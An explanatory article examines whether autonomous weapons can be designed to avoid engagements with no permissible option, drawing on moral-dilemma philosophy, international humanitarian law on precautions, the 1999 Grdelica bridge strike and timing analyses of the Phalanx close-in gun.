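# Autonomous weapons in fast engagements: can they be designed to avoid situations with no permissible option?

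## What an autonomous weapon is, and what it means to have no permissible option

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once a person has activated it. Some defend ships, vehicles and bases by shooting down incoming missiles. Others fly over an area and strike vehicles or radars that their sensors identify. An engagement may last only seconds, and in that time a civilian car may enter the blast area, or the object on the radar may prove to be an airliner. The weapon may then have no permissible option, meaning that every option it has left, including doing nothing, would break a moral or legal rule. Whether designers can prevent this depends partly on engineering and partly on what the rules require. Philosophers disagree about whether an agent can ever be left with no morally acceptable option.

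### Definitions and levels of supervision

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) defines autonomous weapons in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) as systems that select targets and apply force to them without human intervention. After a person activates the weapon, it attacks when its sensor readings match a general "target profile", such as the shape, speed or radar signature of a type of military vehicle. That person may therefore not know which object it will strike, or when. The definition does not require artificial intelligence, and it includes landmines. It excludes drones that steer themselves towards a target a person has chosen, and software that only recommends targets.

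The US Department of Defense uses nearly the same definition in its directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), though it excludes mines from the directive's scope. It also separates several degrees of human involvement:

- On a remotely operated platform, a person somewhere else actively controls the vehicle. The term describes where the operator sits. If that operator also picks each target, the weapon is not autonomous.
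- A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A homing missile that finds its own way to a chosen tank formation belongs here.
- An operator-supervised weapon is autonomous, but its operator can watch it and halt an attack while it is under way. The department's definition adds that the operator must be able to do so "before unacceptable levels of damage occur".
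- An unsupervised autonomous weapon gives nobody that ability once it is active.

The same weapon can be autonomous or semi-autonomous depending on the rules for its use. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes the Altius drones of the US company Anduril, which can find and track targets by themselves. According to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, an operator still makes the final decision on each strike, which makes these potentially autonomous weapons semi-autonomous in use. By contrast, the V2U, a munition that Russia deployed in February 2025, can reportedly choose and attack targets without an operator, even where jamming has cut its radio link.

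Most autonomous weapons now in service work within narrow limits. The ICRC reports that armed forces generally use them only against military objects such as missiles, radars and warships, mostly where no civilians are present, and that a human operator supervises almost all of them in real time. But a June 2026 Bloomberg story, which NDTV carried as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, described a revised US targeting doctrine that envisages AI initiating actions while people monitor it. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. The White House has ordered a review of the 2023 directive, so its definitions may change.

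### Distinction and proportionality

Under international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, the lawfulness of an attack depends mainly on two rules. Distinction allows attacks only on combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack whose expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage that the attacker anticipates. An attack on a truck full of ammunition, for example, satisfies distinction because the truck is a military objective, but it may still be disproportionate if the explosion would also kill the people in a passing ambulance. There is no formula for weighing civilian lives against military advantage, and the comparison depends on the circumstances of each attack. Attackers must also take precautions, which include cancelling or suspending an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

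These duties bind people. The ICRC says that human commanders and combatants must judge whether an attack is lawful, and that a human always makes the decision to launch, even if a machine carries out technical steps afterwards. Calling an option "permissible" for a weapon is therefore shorthand for saying that the people who built, launched or supervise the weapon would break no requirement if it took that option.

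### Moral dilemmas

Philosophers have long argued over situations in which an agent does wrong whatever she does. Terrance McConnell's *Moral Dilemmas*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, lists the features of such a case: morality requires the agent to do each of two actions, she can do either, and she cannot do both. Many conflicts with these features can still be resolved. Plato's Socrates imagines a man who has borrowed a weapon from a friend who is now out of his mind and wants it back. The duty to return what one has borrowed conflicts with the duty to protect people from harm, but protection clearly comes first, so the man may keep the weapon. This dilemma is only apparent, because in a genuine one neither requirement overrides the other. The usual example of a genuine dilemma is William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, in which a concentration camp guard tells a mother to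 choose which of her two children will die, and that both will die if she refuses.

Not knowing which option is permissible is different from having no permissible option. *A Moral Argument Against Moral Dilemmas* (2013) points out that an agent who cannot tell which action is right risks doing wrong, but one of her options may still be right. A weapon faces this uncertainty when its camera shows a white van that might be an ambulance. Better information would settle the matter, and without it, designers can program the weapon to stop when the identification is uncertain. Neither remedy helps in a genuine dilemma, where the facts are clear and every option is still wrong.

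A second distinction is whether the agent caused the dilemma. Someone who knowingly makes two conflicting promises causes his own dilemma, whereas Sophie's was imposed on her by the guard. The difference matters a good deal for weapons because a person launched the weapon and could often have launched it elsewhere, later or not at all.

In *Moral Dilemmas and Consistency* (1980), the American philosopher Ruth Barcan Marcus argued that moral dilemmas are real and that we ought to arrange our lives and institutions so that they arise as seldom as possible. Greenspan (1983) summarises her starting point with a doctor who has two patients equally in need of him. He ought to save each, but he cannot save both. Critics had taken cases like this as a sign that the moral rules involved contradict one another. Marcus replied that a set of rules is consistent if there is some possible world in which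 people could obey all of them. The doctor's rules pass that test, since on most days two patients do not need him at the same moment. The conflict therefore comes from the circumstances, over which people have some control. The duty to prevent such conflicts applies before an emergency, when a hospital, for example, can still put a second doctor on call.

Kant, Mill and W. D. Ross all assumed that an adequate moral theory leaves no room for genuine dilemmas. Later opponents of dilemmas have defended this assumption with an argument from the logic of obligation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out. If an agent ought to do A and ought to do B, but doing B means not doing A, then she also ought not to do A. A is then both required and forbidden, which contradicts a basic principle of that logic. Defenders of dilemmas commonly reject the assumption that if an act is required,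 whatever it brings with it is required too. Opponents accept that assumption and deny that the agent had two separate duties. On their reading, Sophie has one duty, to save one child or the other, just as a swimmer who can reach only one of two drowning people does no wrong by saving either.

That reply is less convincing when every option is forbidden than when too many are required. The encyclopedia calls the first case a prohibition dilemma and the second an obligation dilemma, and reports an argument by Peter Vallentyne that plausible principles of logic may rule out obligation dilemmas without ruling out prohibition dilemmas. A weapon with no permissible option is in a prohibition dilemma. Whether such dilemmas can occur depends largely on whether any of the prohibitions is absolute. *The Moral Theory Behind Moral Dilemmas* describes a theory on which an agent must always weigh all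 the reasons and act on the balance. On that theory, the least bad option is permissible by definition, so dilemmas cannot occur. They may become possible again if the theory includes absolute prohibitions.

The dispute matters less to a weapon's designer than it first appears. Marcus's duty applies directly to whoever builds and launches the weapon. Someone who denies that dilemmas exist can still hold that it is wrong to launch a munition into traffic when nobody can stop it, and that the wrong occurs at launch. The two sides disagree about a weapon that already has only bad options. If the least bad option is always permissible, a machine that picks it has done all that could be required. But if Marcus is right, the outcome is still a wrong, and somebody may owe the victims an apology or compensation.

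### The problem stated formally

Let A(t) be the set of actions that the weapon can still carry out at time t, including simply carrying on. Let P(t) be the set of actions that the moral or legal requirement under discussion permits at t, whether or not the weapon can still perform them. A forced choice exists when the two sets share no member:

A(t) ∩ P(t) = ∅

A weapon can run out of permissible options in two ways. An action can leave A(t) because it becomes physically impossible, as when a diving munition gets too low to pull up, or leave P(t) because events make it impermissible, as when a civilian comes within reach of the blast. The last permissible stop is the latest moment at which some way of halting is still in both sets. A stop-before-choice design halts the weapon by then, or keeps it out of the situation altogether. Neither "last permissible stop" nor "stop-before-choice design"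 is an established technical term.

Robotics has a close counterpart in the inevitable collision state, which Fraichard and Asama define in *Inevitable collision states* as one from which a collision eventually follows whatever path the robot takes. A textbook section, *The region of inevitable collision*, gives the example of a vehicle travelling at 100 kilometres an hour, 2 metres from a large wall. The vehicle won't hit the wall for another seven hundredths of a second, but no braking or steering can prevent the collision. The region of such states grows dramatically with speed. If "collision" is replaced with "breach of a rule", the definition describes a forced choice. In both cases, a controller that checks only whether anything is wrong at present will detect the problem too late, so it has to check whether a way out will still exist a moment from now.

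Althoff, Althoff and colleagues report in *Probabilistic Collision State Checker for Crowded Environments* that, among many people or robots, the region from which a collision is unavoidable often becomes so large that a strictly checked robot must stop and wait too often. Their method instead estimates the probability of a collision and lets the robot proceed if it accepts a certain risk. Military planners face a similar trade-off. The Department of Defense wants the risk of unintended attacks reduced to "acceptable levels" while the weapon still does its job, and states that this does not mean never engaging a target. If a weapon designed to stop before a forced choice is to be fielded, it must therefore tolerate some risk of facing one, and somebody has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

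### A truck and an ambulance

An invented example shows how a weapon can run out of permissible options. A loitering munition, a small armed drone that circles until it finds a target and then dives into it, has found a truck carrying ammunition along a country road. Its warhead is dangerous within 20 metres. An empty field lies on one side of the road, and people are walking along the verge on the other. Once in its dive, the munition can strike the truck, climb away, crash in the field or swerve onto the verge. The requirement under discussion is proportionality, and the example assumes that destroying one truck does not justify killing an ambulance crew and their patient, or the people on the verge.

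| Seconds before impact | What happens | Available | Permissible and available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | The dive begins, with no other vehicle near the truck | Strike, climb, field, verge | Strike, climb, field |
| 5 | An ambulance draws alongside the truck and stays there | Strike, climb, field, verge | Climb, field |
| Just under 4 | The munition is too low to climb away | Strike, field, verge | Field |
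| 2 | Last moment to turn for the field | Strike, field, verge | Field |
| Less than 2 | The field is out of reach | Strike, verge | None |

The munition can permissibly stop its attack until 2 seconds before impact. After that, it has no permissible option. Even doing nothing is impermissible, because the munition would continue its dive and hit the truck.

The time budget is the interval between detecting the problem and the last moment when acting can still change the outcome. Here it is 3 seconds. Suppose onboard software needs 1 second to recognise the ambulance and half a second to begin the turn. It succeeds with 1.5 seconds to spare. Now suppose a supervising operator has to do it. The video takes 1 second to arrive, the operator needs 2 seconds to understand it and press the button, and the command takes half a second to reach the munition and start the turn. The total is 3.5 seconds,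 so the turn starts half a second too late.

No computer or person can react fast enough to prevent the forced choice if the ambulance comes alongside 1.5 seconds before impact, because the munition can no longer reach the field. So 2 seconds before impact, the munition should continue only if nothing can get within 20 metres of the truck in the time left. An ambulance gaining on the truck at 15 metres a second closes 30 metres in that time, so the road behind the truck must be clear for 50 metres. An oncoming vehicle closing at 45 metres a second closes 90, so the road ahead must be clear for 110. If a bend hides the road beyond 80 metres ahead of the truck, the munition has to turn away even though its camera shows nothing wrong.

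Engineers can also make the last permissible stop later. If they add a fuze that the munition can switch off until half a second before impact, and the unexploded body would do the ambulance little harm, the munition needs a clear stretch of only about 28 metres behind the truck and 43 ahead. It could then attack on far more roads without a greater risk of a forced choice.

### Is not firing always permissible?

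Many designs rest on the assumption that a weapon can always fall back on the null response, the output "do not fire". If that response is permissible at every moment of an engagement, a weapon that has not yet fired can never face a forced choice, and the design problem is to make it hold fire whenever there is doubt.

In attack, the assumption that a weapon can always permissibly hold its fire is mostly sound. Distinction and proportionality forbid certain attacks but do not require anyone to attack, so an armed force that holds its fire complies with both, though it loses a military advantage. The moral case for letting the truck go is slightly less secure, since it might be carrying rockets that will hit a town that evening. The assumption also covers only the time before launch. A munition already in its dive can no longer hold fire, so it needs some other way to stop the attack.

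Defence is harder because holding fire can leave people in danger. Some roboticists cannot guarantee that a robot among moving obstacles will never be in a collision, so they guarantee instead that it will be standing still if one happens. That is a sensible fallback for a robot in a corridor, where the danger comes largely from its own movement. When a missile is heading for a ship with 200 people aboard, the danger comes from the missile, and holding fire does nothing to reduce it. Holding fire would not violate distinction or proportionality, but it might violate the captain's moral duty to protect the crew. If the captain cannot tell whether the radar track is a missile or an airliner, the conflict comes from a lack of information, and better sensors could resolve it. But even when the captain is certain that it is a missile, a passenger ferry may be in the line of fire, so that shooting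 endangers the ferry's passengers and not shooting abandons the crew. The enemy has imposed that situation and determined how long the captain has to respond. The captain could only have influenced it earlier, by choosing where the ship sailed and how close it came to the ferry.

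## The railway bridge at Grdelica, 1999: the legal duty to take precautions when seconds remain

On 12 April 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an allied aircraft attacked a railway bridge at Grdelica in eastern Serbia. A passenger train ran onto the bridge while the first bomb was in the air, and the bomb hit the train. The crew then released a second bomb at the bridge, and it also hit the train. People chose the target and guided the bombs, so the weapons were not autonomous. The strike is still relevant to autonomous weapons because the crew had only seconds to react to the train, and a committee later examined whether they had done what the law requires.

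### The two bombs

In its *Final Report to the Prosecutor* (2000), the committee advised the prosecutor of the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) on whether to open an investigation into the air campaign. It worked only from documents, most of them public, and did not visit the site.

The five-carriage train was travelling from Belgrade to Ristovac, on the Macedonian border, when the first bomb cut its second coach in half at about 11.40 in the morning. The bridge was still standing, so the person controlling the weapon aimed the second bomb at the end opposite the one from which the train had come. But the first impact had made the train slide forward, and the second bomb hit parts of it too. The committee reported at least ten people killed and at least 15 injured. Human Rights Watch (2000) counted 20 civilians killed.

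General Wesley Clark, NATO's supreme commander in Europe, gave the alliance's explanation at a press conference the next day. He said the pilot had launched the bomb from many miles away and was watching his aim point on a screen about 5 inches across. The train appeared less than a second before impact, too late to divert the bomb. When the second bomb arrived, smoke and cloud hid the bridge, and the pilot could not see that the train had moved.

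Ekkehard Wenz, a German researcher, studied the cockpit video that NATO had released and questioned whether it ran at real speed. He estimated that the crew had considerably longer to react than it suggested. The committee did not settle the question, but reasoned that even on Wenz's estimate the person guiding the bomb had "less than 7 or 8 seconds in all probability", in a fast aircraft and probably while doing several other things. Wenz also claimed that the crew had aimed at the train. This did not persuade the committee, because the cross hairs stay on the bridge throughout and the train comes into view only after the bomb's release.

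The speed of the film matters because it determines how much time the operator had. No operator could have done anything in less than a second, but one as quick as the operator in the truck example, who needed 3.5 seconds, would have had time to act in 7 seconds if the bomb could still be steered clear of the bridge. The committee did not establish whether it could. In either case, the surest precaution was to look further up the line. A train doing 90 kilometres an hour (an assumed figure) covers 175 metres in 7 seconds, so somebody had to be able to see at least that much track beyond the bridge at the last moment when the bomb could still be diverted. A pilot concentrating on one aim point on a small screen could not easily do that.

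The committee accepted that the bridge was a legitimate military objective. NATO had described it as part of a supply route for Serb forces in Kosovo. The committee found no sufficient basis for investigating the first bomb, because the crew had aimed at the bridge and had failed, over a very short time, to notice the train. Its members disagreed about whether the crew had been reckless with the second bomb, but they agreed that the prosecutor should not investigate. They also found nothing that warranted an inquiry into more senior officers.

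The second bomb is much harder to excuse. The crew now knew that a train was on or near the bridge, and they could have flown home without breaking any rule, so they did not face a forced choice. The bridge could still have been attacked that evening. According to Clark, the pilot believed he still had to complete his mission. Aiming at the other end of the bridge gave little protection, since Wenz put its length at 50 metres and a five-carriage train is normally longer. Amnesty International's *"Collateral Damage" or Unlawful Killings?* (2000) includes the strike in its review of violations of the laws of war, and critics complained that NATO did not suspend the attack once it was evident that the first bomb had hit civilians.

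The decision not to investigate does not mean that the crew took adequate precautions. The committee was looking for crimes, and the crime of unlawful attack requires intention or recklessness. A merely careless crew would not have committed it, although their state might still have failed in its duty to take precautions.

### The duties in Article 57

That duty is set out in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The ICTY committee noted in 2000 that neither the United States nor France had ratified it. France has since joined, but the United States, India and Israel have not. Article 57's main precautions still bind them under customary international law, which applies to states whether or not they have signed a treaty. The ICRC lists a customary rule for each of these precautions, from verifying targets to cancelling attacks. The American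 law professor Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, agrees that the article's central paragraph binds every state. He also quotes a 2019 speech in which Paul Ney, then the Pentagon's general counsel, acknowledged an obligation to take feasible precautions to protect civilians.

Armed forces must take constant care to spare civilians in all military operations, including the movement of troops and supplies, so the duty applies to an autonomous weapon even before it has found a target. Jensen cites two other lawyers, Chris Jenks and Rain Liivoja, who infer from this duty that an autonomous aircraft should be able to avoid civilian air traffic and should not crash into civilian property when it loses contact with its operator.

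Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. *Out of the Loop* (Schmitt and Thurnher, 2013) argues that, for an autonomous weapon, this means using every sensor that would make identification more reliable. If a reconnaissance drone could first narrow down where the enemy is, the attacker must send it when feasible. The ICRC doubts that a check made before launch stays valid for every kind of target. A tank is military by nature and remains so, but a bridge that enemy troops are about to cross is a military objective only because of circumstances, which may change while the weapon is on its way. The ICRC therefore wants a treaty to restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, which would probably rule out using one against the bridge at Grdelica.

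Attackers must choose weapons and tactics to avoid, or at least minimise, civilian harm. Schmitt and Thurnher regard this duty as the key to the controversy. If a weapon under human control would do the same job with less expected harm to civilians, and without significant risk to its operator or the mission, using the autonomous one is illegal. The rule can also support using autonomous weapons. If an autonomous weapon has better sensors than any available crewed aircraft, banning it would leave the attacker free to use the more dangerous aircraft. Attackers must also warn civilians where circumstances permit and, when several targets offer a similar advantage, choose the one that endangers civilians least.

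An attacker must refrain from any attack that would break the rule of proportionality. Schmitt and Thurnher doubted that machines would soon be able to judge military advantage on their own. They suggested that people could program a limit in advance, for example that destroying an enemy tank in intense fighting may kill at most one civilian. If destroying a tank does not justify even one civilian death at a certain stage of the war, the commander does not deploy the weapon. At Grdelica such a limit would have been hard to apply, because a camera cannot count the passengers inside a railway carriage. A designer would do better to program the weapon to turn away from any bridge with a train on it or approaching it.

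Attackers must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the civilian harm will be excessive. Two days after Grdelica, NATO aircraft bombed vehicle convoys near Djakovica in Kosovo, beginning at about 11.10. At around 12.40 someone involved in the attack voiced doubt about what the vehicles were, and at about 13.00 an order suspended the attacks until the target could be verified. By then 70 to 75 civilians were dead. The ICTY committee noted in the crews' favour that they stopped as soon as they became aware of civilians. It also quoted Human Rights Watch's objection that NATO had assumed the targets were military without positively identifying them.

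Djakovica shows a weakness in the duty to cancel, which applies only once a problem has become apparent. A weapon that cannot tell a tractor from a troop carrier may never detect the problem. The duty to verify partly makes up for this. Schmitt and Thurnher give the example of a weapon that can distinguish airliners from military aircraft. Using it with the relevant sensors switched off, where airliners might be present, would clearly be unlawful.

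### What is feasible in a few seconds

Several of these duties require only what is feasible, which means what is practically possible in the circumstances at the time, given both humanitarian and military considerations. The ICTY committee called the obligation to verify "high but not absolute". It gave commanders and crews some discretion over which resources to use, and was unwilling to condemn a system of precautions that usually worked for failing in a few cases. Schmitt and Thurnher treat feasibility as a question of reasonableness. For example, an attacker need not risk a reconnaissance drone that is needed for a more valuable target elsewhere.

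On this definition, more may be feasible for a machine than for a pilot. The committee made allowance for a crew who had to fly their aircraft and avoid enemy fire while they guided the bomb. It also saw nothing unlawful in flying above the reach of air defences, although a pilot at 15,000 feet may be unable to verify a target with the naked eye. An uncrewed weapon can fly lower or take longer over its approach without putting a crew at risk. Schmitt and Thurnher mention that it could even hold its fire until it was shot at. They still count the weapon's survival as a military consideration, so its owner does not have to sacrifice it for every small gain in certainty.

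The time available also depends on the attacker's earlier choices. An operator with half a second left has no feasible precautions to take, so if feasibility were judged only at that moment, attackers using the fastest and least controllable weapons would have the lightest duties. The ICRC rejects that result, holding that using an autonomous weapon does not excuse an attacker from precautions that another weapon would have allowed. If an autonomous weapon strikes too fast for anyone to intervene, and a slower one would have given an operator time to prevent civilian harm, the law may require the slower one. By this reasoning, the 7 seconds at Grdelica matter less than the earlier decision to attack a working railway from many miles away with a narrow view of the track.

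### Doubt about who is a civilian

Article 50 of the same protocol requires an attacker who is unsure whether a person is a civilian to treat that person as one. Lawyers generally regard this presumption as customary law too, which means it also binds states outside the treaty. Article 52 contains a similar presumption for objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as houses and schools, but lawyers disagree about whether that one is customary.

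According to Schmitt and Thurnher, the presumption forbids an attack only when the doubt would make a reasonable attacker in the same position hesitate, and a reasonable attacker tolerates more doubt in the middle of a battle than in a quiet area. To apply this test, they suggest, a weapon's software might estimate the probability that a person is a lawful target, lowering it if the person is small enough to be a child and raising it if the person fires a weapon. The weapon would not attack if the doubt exceeded a set level. They admit that building this would be very difficult. A commander would also have to not use the weapon wherever the set level allowed too much doubt for the surroundings.

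The ICRC thinks numbers cannot capture the judgement needed when targets are people. A soldier putting down his rifle to surrender and one about to shoulder it may look almost the same to a sensor, and a person's status can change within seconds. This objection is weaker for a weapon that attacks only radars or warships, where the main question is whether its sensors have recognised the right kind of object.

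Article 50's presumption of civilian status would have helped little at Grdelica. It applies when there is doubt about whether a person is a civilian, and nobody doubted that the people on a passenger train were civilians. The crew did not see the train before the first bomb hit it, and could not see where the train had gone before the second bomb hit. Smoke creates doubt about whether anyone is there at all. That doubt falls under the duty to do everything feasible to assess the expected harm. A weapon programmed only to spare people it cannot classify would fly on into the smoke because it would have detected nobody to classify. Its designers have to separately program it to turn away when it loses sight of an area where civilians may be.

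### Who must take precautions, and when

The duties to verify, choose means and refrain fall on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". At the conference that drafted the protocol, Switzerland complained that this wording could burden junior soldiers with responsibilities that belonged to senior ranks. According to the 1987 commentary on the treaty, most delegations wanted a single provision that also covered close combat, where a junior officer may have to decide the fate of civilians. The clause on cancelling an attack does not specify who must cancel it. This hardly matters in a crewed aircraft, because the crew can notice a problem and act on it. If nobody is watching an autonomous weapon, it is unclear to whom the problem must become apparent.

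The ICRC says that people must make the legal assessment before they activate the weapon, and the 2026 edition of its position paper adds that they cannot delegate it to machine processes. In the ICRC's view, the rules assume that a person will assess the particular context, and the attack begins at activation because that is the last point at which a person is certain to be involved. On this view, the user must foresee every strike the weapon might carry out, over the whole area and period in which it is active, and be sure that each would be lawful. That is possible only with tight limits on targets, area and duration. The ICRC acknowledges that others disagree about when an attack begins.

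Jensen argues that the law requires a certain analysis but does not require a human to perform it. States disagree about how much human control is necessary, so in his view no rule demands human judgement when a weapon selects its target. He points out that soldiers already rely heavily on others. A pilot in bad weather may release a bomb on a target he cannot see, trusting the officers who approved the target and the computer that guides the bomb. Jensen thinks people remain responsible for what autonomous weapons do, because "those who plan or decide" includes the commanders who send the weapon into battle. He would hold weapons to the best possible application of the rules, even if a machine achieved it. But he accepts that technology in 2020 could not match human judgement, so his argument establishes that the law allows a machine to perform the analysis but leaves open whether anyone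 can build one that does it well enough.

Schmitt and Thurnher argue that people make the decision partly when they program the weapon, but mainly when they order its launch. The software limits how much harm and doubt the weapon may accept, and when it reaches these "shut-down criteria" it breaks off or asks for guidance. The legal question is then whether it was reasonable to send a weapon with those limits into that environment. In their view, the decision to launch generally becomes less reasonable the longer the weapon operates after its last human instructions. For example, the weapon may rely on a study of when people normally use a road, and those habits can change.

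Under all three positions, people are responsible, and anyone who sent an unsupervised weapon to attack a working railway bridge would be at fault if it could not recognise a train. The positions differ if the weapon can recognise trains and reliably turns away from them. For Jensen, that could be enough if the weapon also complied with the other rules. Schmitt and Thurnher would ask whether the commander had good reason to trust it in that valley on that day. The ICRC holds that neither technical features nor instructions given in advance are enough on their own to fulfil the duty to take precautions. It would still expect a person to have limited the attack to a time and place with no civilians present.

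State practice does not settle the dispute. In 2019 a United Nations expert group on autonomous weapons affirmed that human judgement is essential to ensure that their use complies with the law, and the ICRC relies on that statement. Jensen replies that the states concerned have never accepted that a human must be involved in selecting and engaging targets. Both can be right, because the group's statement does not specify when the judgement must occur. The text of Article 57 supports the ICRC insofar as planning and deciding are things that people do. It gives less support to the idea that people must plan and decide again in the last seconds, which gunners who fire over a hill have never been able to do.

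### Does the duty to cancel require a weapon that can be cancelled?

The duty to cancel unlawful attacks does not by itself oblige anyone to build a weapon that can be recalled. Armies have always used weapons they could not stop once released. Jensen quotes Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, two American defence analysts, who trace the problem back to the first person who threw a rock in anger. Nobody can stop an artillery shell in flight, but that does not make artillery unlawful. The gunner must keep checking until he fires, after which cancelling is no longer feasible.

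Jensen nevertheless holds that every autonomous weapon must be able to cancel or suspend an attack, and that states should test for this when they review new weapons. He does not explain at length why an autonomous weapon should meet a standard that a shell does not, but a good reason is that a shell is in the air only briefly and flies towards a place somebody has chosen. The Israeli Harpy NG, a munition that searches for enemy radars, can stay up for as long as nine hours, by an account he cites. A great deal can change on the ground in that time, and the person who launched the munition does not know where it will strike. If the attack begins at activation, the duty to cancel applies throughout the flight. If it begins only when the weapon selects a radar, the duty to refrain from unlawful attacks still applies until that moment, and somebody or something must be able to act on it.

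The choice of means provides a firmer basis for the duty. When two autonomous weapons would do the job equally well but an operator can deactivate only one of them quickly, the ICRC holds that the law may in some circumstances require the commander to use that one. This duty depends on what the armed force owns, so a state that never bought a weapon that could be stopped would have no better option to choose. The ICRC tries to address this by insisting that designers let users monitor an autonomous weapon and deactivate it in time. Where they do not, the weapon needs a mechanism that destroys or neutralises it, with a backup that deactivates it once it no longer serves its purpose.

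Jensen's requirement is looser about who stops the attack, since he would accept a weapon that cancels it based on its own sensor data. It is also more demanding in one respect, because a timer that destroys a munition after an hour limits how long it is dangerous but doesn't protect a train that appears 7 seconds before impact. In that situation, a stop-before-choice design needs a sensor that can detect the approaching train and a way for a person or software to divert the weapon.

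### Can the law leave a commander with no lawful option?

Before launch, a commander can almost always lawfully hold fire, since the law seldom requires an attack. After launch it may be too late to prevent the harm, but the law still rarely leaves the attacker with no lawful option. Proportionality depends on what he could expect when deciding to attack, and he has to cancel only where cancelling is feasible. In the truck example, the munition can no longer reach the empty field during its last 2 seconds. Nobody could lawfully choose to launch an attack with that result. But if the ambulance was unforeseeable, the person who launched the munition may have broken no rule, and if it was foreseeable, he had already broken one when he launched. In either case, the inability to stop adds no further breach. Whatever the legal answer, the deaths could still be a moral wrong on Marcus's view.

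A commander who is defending people may also have a legal duty to protect them. The protocol defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary "whether in offence or in defence", so the rules on civilian harm also apply to shooting down an incoming missile. An air-defence battery might be able to hit a missile bound for a power station only when it is above a crowded stadium, where the falling debris would kill far more people than the missile would. The commander must hold fire if the expected harm to the crowd is excessive. Article 58 requires states to protect civilians under their control against the dangers of military operations, but only to the maximum extent feasible, and it lists measures such as moving civilians away from military objectives. Human rights law can also require a state to protect lives, though the European Court of Human Rights has held that this duty must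 not impose an impossible or disproportionate burden. The commander can comply with all these duties by holding fire, sounding the alarm and getting the power station's staff into shelter.

If the expected harm from the debris is not excessive, the commander may fire, and a duty to protect the people at the power station may then require it. The two kinds of duty conflict only if one of them requires an interception however much harm it would cause, as a standing order to shoot down every missile would. Schmitt and Thurnher note that soldiers must disobey a manifestly unlawful order. An officer with seconds left may be unable to tell whether the order is unlawful in that case, so whoever writes it has to specify beforehand where the battery must not fire.

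## Ship and base defence guns that fire automatically: when stopping is not safe

If a ship holds fire when a missile is heading for it, the crew may die. Many warships therefore carry a gun that can find a missile and shoot it down without waiting for an order, and the US Army has put the same gun on trailers to protect its bases.

### The Phalanx and C-RAM

The best known of these guns is the American Phalanx, which first went to sea in 1980. The US Navy's fact sheet *MK 15* (2021) describes it as the innermost layer of a ship's defences, for missiles and aircraft that have got past the longer-range weapons. Its radar and computer search for targets, assess whether they are threats, track them, fire, and check whether they have been destroyed. Against missiles and aircraft it fires 4,500 rounds a minute, so its magazine of 1,550 rounds lasts about 20 seconds. Under automatic control it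 ranks threats at about 9,100 metres and engages them at about 3,600, according to *Description for Phalanx* on the naval reference site NavWeaps.

The crew can keep the gun in standby, where it does not fire, or put it in automatic engagement mode, where it fires at whatever its computer classes as a threat unless somebody stops it. An officer can also give the order to fire. Military Periscope's *20-mm Mk 15 Phalanx CIWS* lists a local control panel for each gun and one remote panel for the ship. The Navy's fact sheet does not specify who may order the automatic mode. The ICRC reports that users of such guns can cancel or suspend an attack, which makes the guns operator-supervised weapons.

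On land, the gun defends bases against rockets, artillery shells and mortar bombs. According to the US Army's *C-RAM transforms defense tactics*, insurgents in Iraq and Afghanistan favoured these weapons, which left soldiers only seconds to take cover. C-RAM, short for counter-rocket, artillery and mortar, is a network that detects an incoming round, warns people on the base and tries to shoot it down. The US Army's *Weapon Systems 2011* (2011) reports that the guns reached units between 2005 and 2007. It lists them separately from the sensing and warning equipment, so a base can have the warnings without the guns.

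### How much time a person has

Suppose a ship's radar first tracks a missile 6 kilometres away. The missile arrives in 20 seconds if it travels at 300 metres a second, a little below the speed of sound, and in 6.7 seconds if it travels at 900 metres a second.

The crew cannot use all of that time, because the gun must break up the missile far enough away to keep the wreckage off the ship. Lendon's *A Houthi missile was just seconds from hitting a US warship* quotes Carl Schuster, an analyst and former US Navy captain, as saying that large pieces can fly up to 500 metres. The table assumes that the gun must fire for 3 seconds to destroy the missile, and must finish before the missile is within 500 metres.

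| Seconds after the radar first tracks the missile at 6 km | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 900 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| It comes within 3,600 m, where the gun can engage | 8.0 | 2.7 |
| Latest moment to open fire | 15.3 | 3.1 |
| It comes within 500 m | 18.3 | 6.1 |
| It hits the ship | 20.0 | 6.7 |

If an operator must approve the shot, and needs 3 seconds to notice and understand the alarm, 4 to check that the object is not a friendly aircraft, and 1 to give the order, approval takes 8 seconds. Against the slower missile, the order comes just as the missile enters the gun's range, so waiting for approval does not delay firing. The faster missile hits the ship more than a second before the operator finishes. Even an operator who needed only 3.5 seconds, like the one in the truck example, would be too late.

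A person therefore has time to decide whether to fire at a single subsonic missile if the radar tracks it early. There is not enough time if the missile is supersonic, if the radar detects it late, or if several missiles arrive together. For example, this operator would need 16 seconds to check two subsonic missiles one after the other, but if both are tracked at the same moment, the gun must open fire on the second missile within 15.3 seconds.

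When the gun is in automatic mode, the operator's only job is to catch its mistakes. To stop it before the first round, the operator must spot a mistake within 8 seconds in the slow case and 2.7 seconds in the fast one. After that, the gun fires another 75 rounds for every second of delay. The Patriot shoot-downs of 2003 show how hard it can be to supervise an automatic weapon.

### USS Gravely, January 2024

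Late on 30 January 2024, Houthi forces in Yemen fired an anti-ship cruise missile towards the Red Sea, and the destroyer USS Gravely shot it down. CENTCOM (2024), the US military command for the Middle East, reported no injuries or damage and did not name the weapon used. A senior defence official later confirmed in Military Times' *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely* (2024) that it was the Phalanx gun, but would not say why the destroyer's longer-range weapons had not stopped the missile earlier.

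Schuster put the missile's speed at about 600 miles an hour and thought the gun destroyed it 4 seconds before it would have hit the ship. At that speed, it would have been about 1,070 metres away, closer than the mile that officials gave, which would have taken it 6 seconds to cover. *US warship intercepts Houthi missile seconds from impact* (Tollast, 2024) gives a typical speed of around 1,100 kilometres an hour for Houthi cruise missiles, which would cover a mile in just over 5 seconds.

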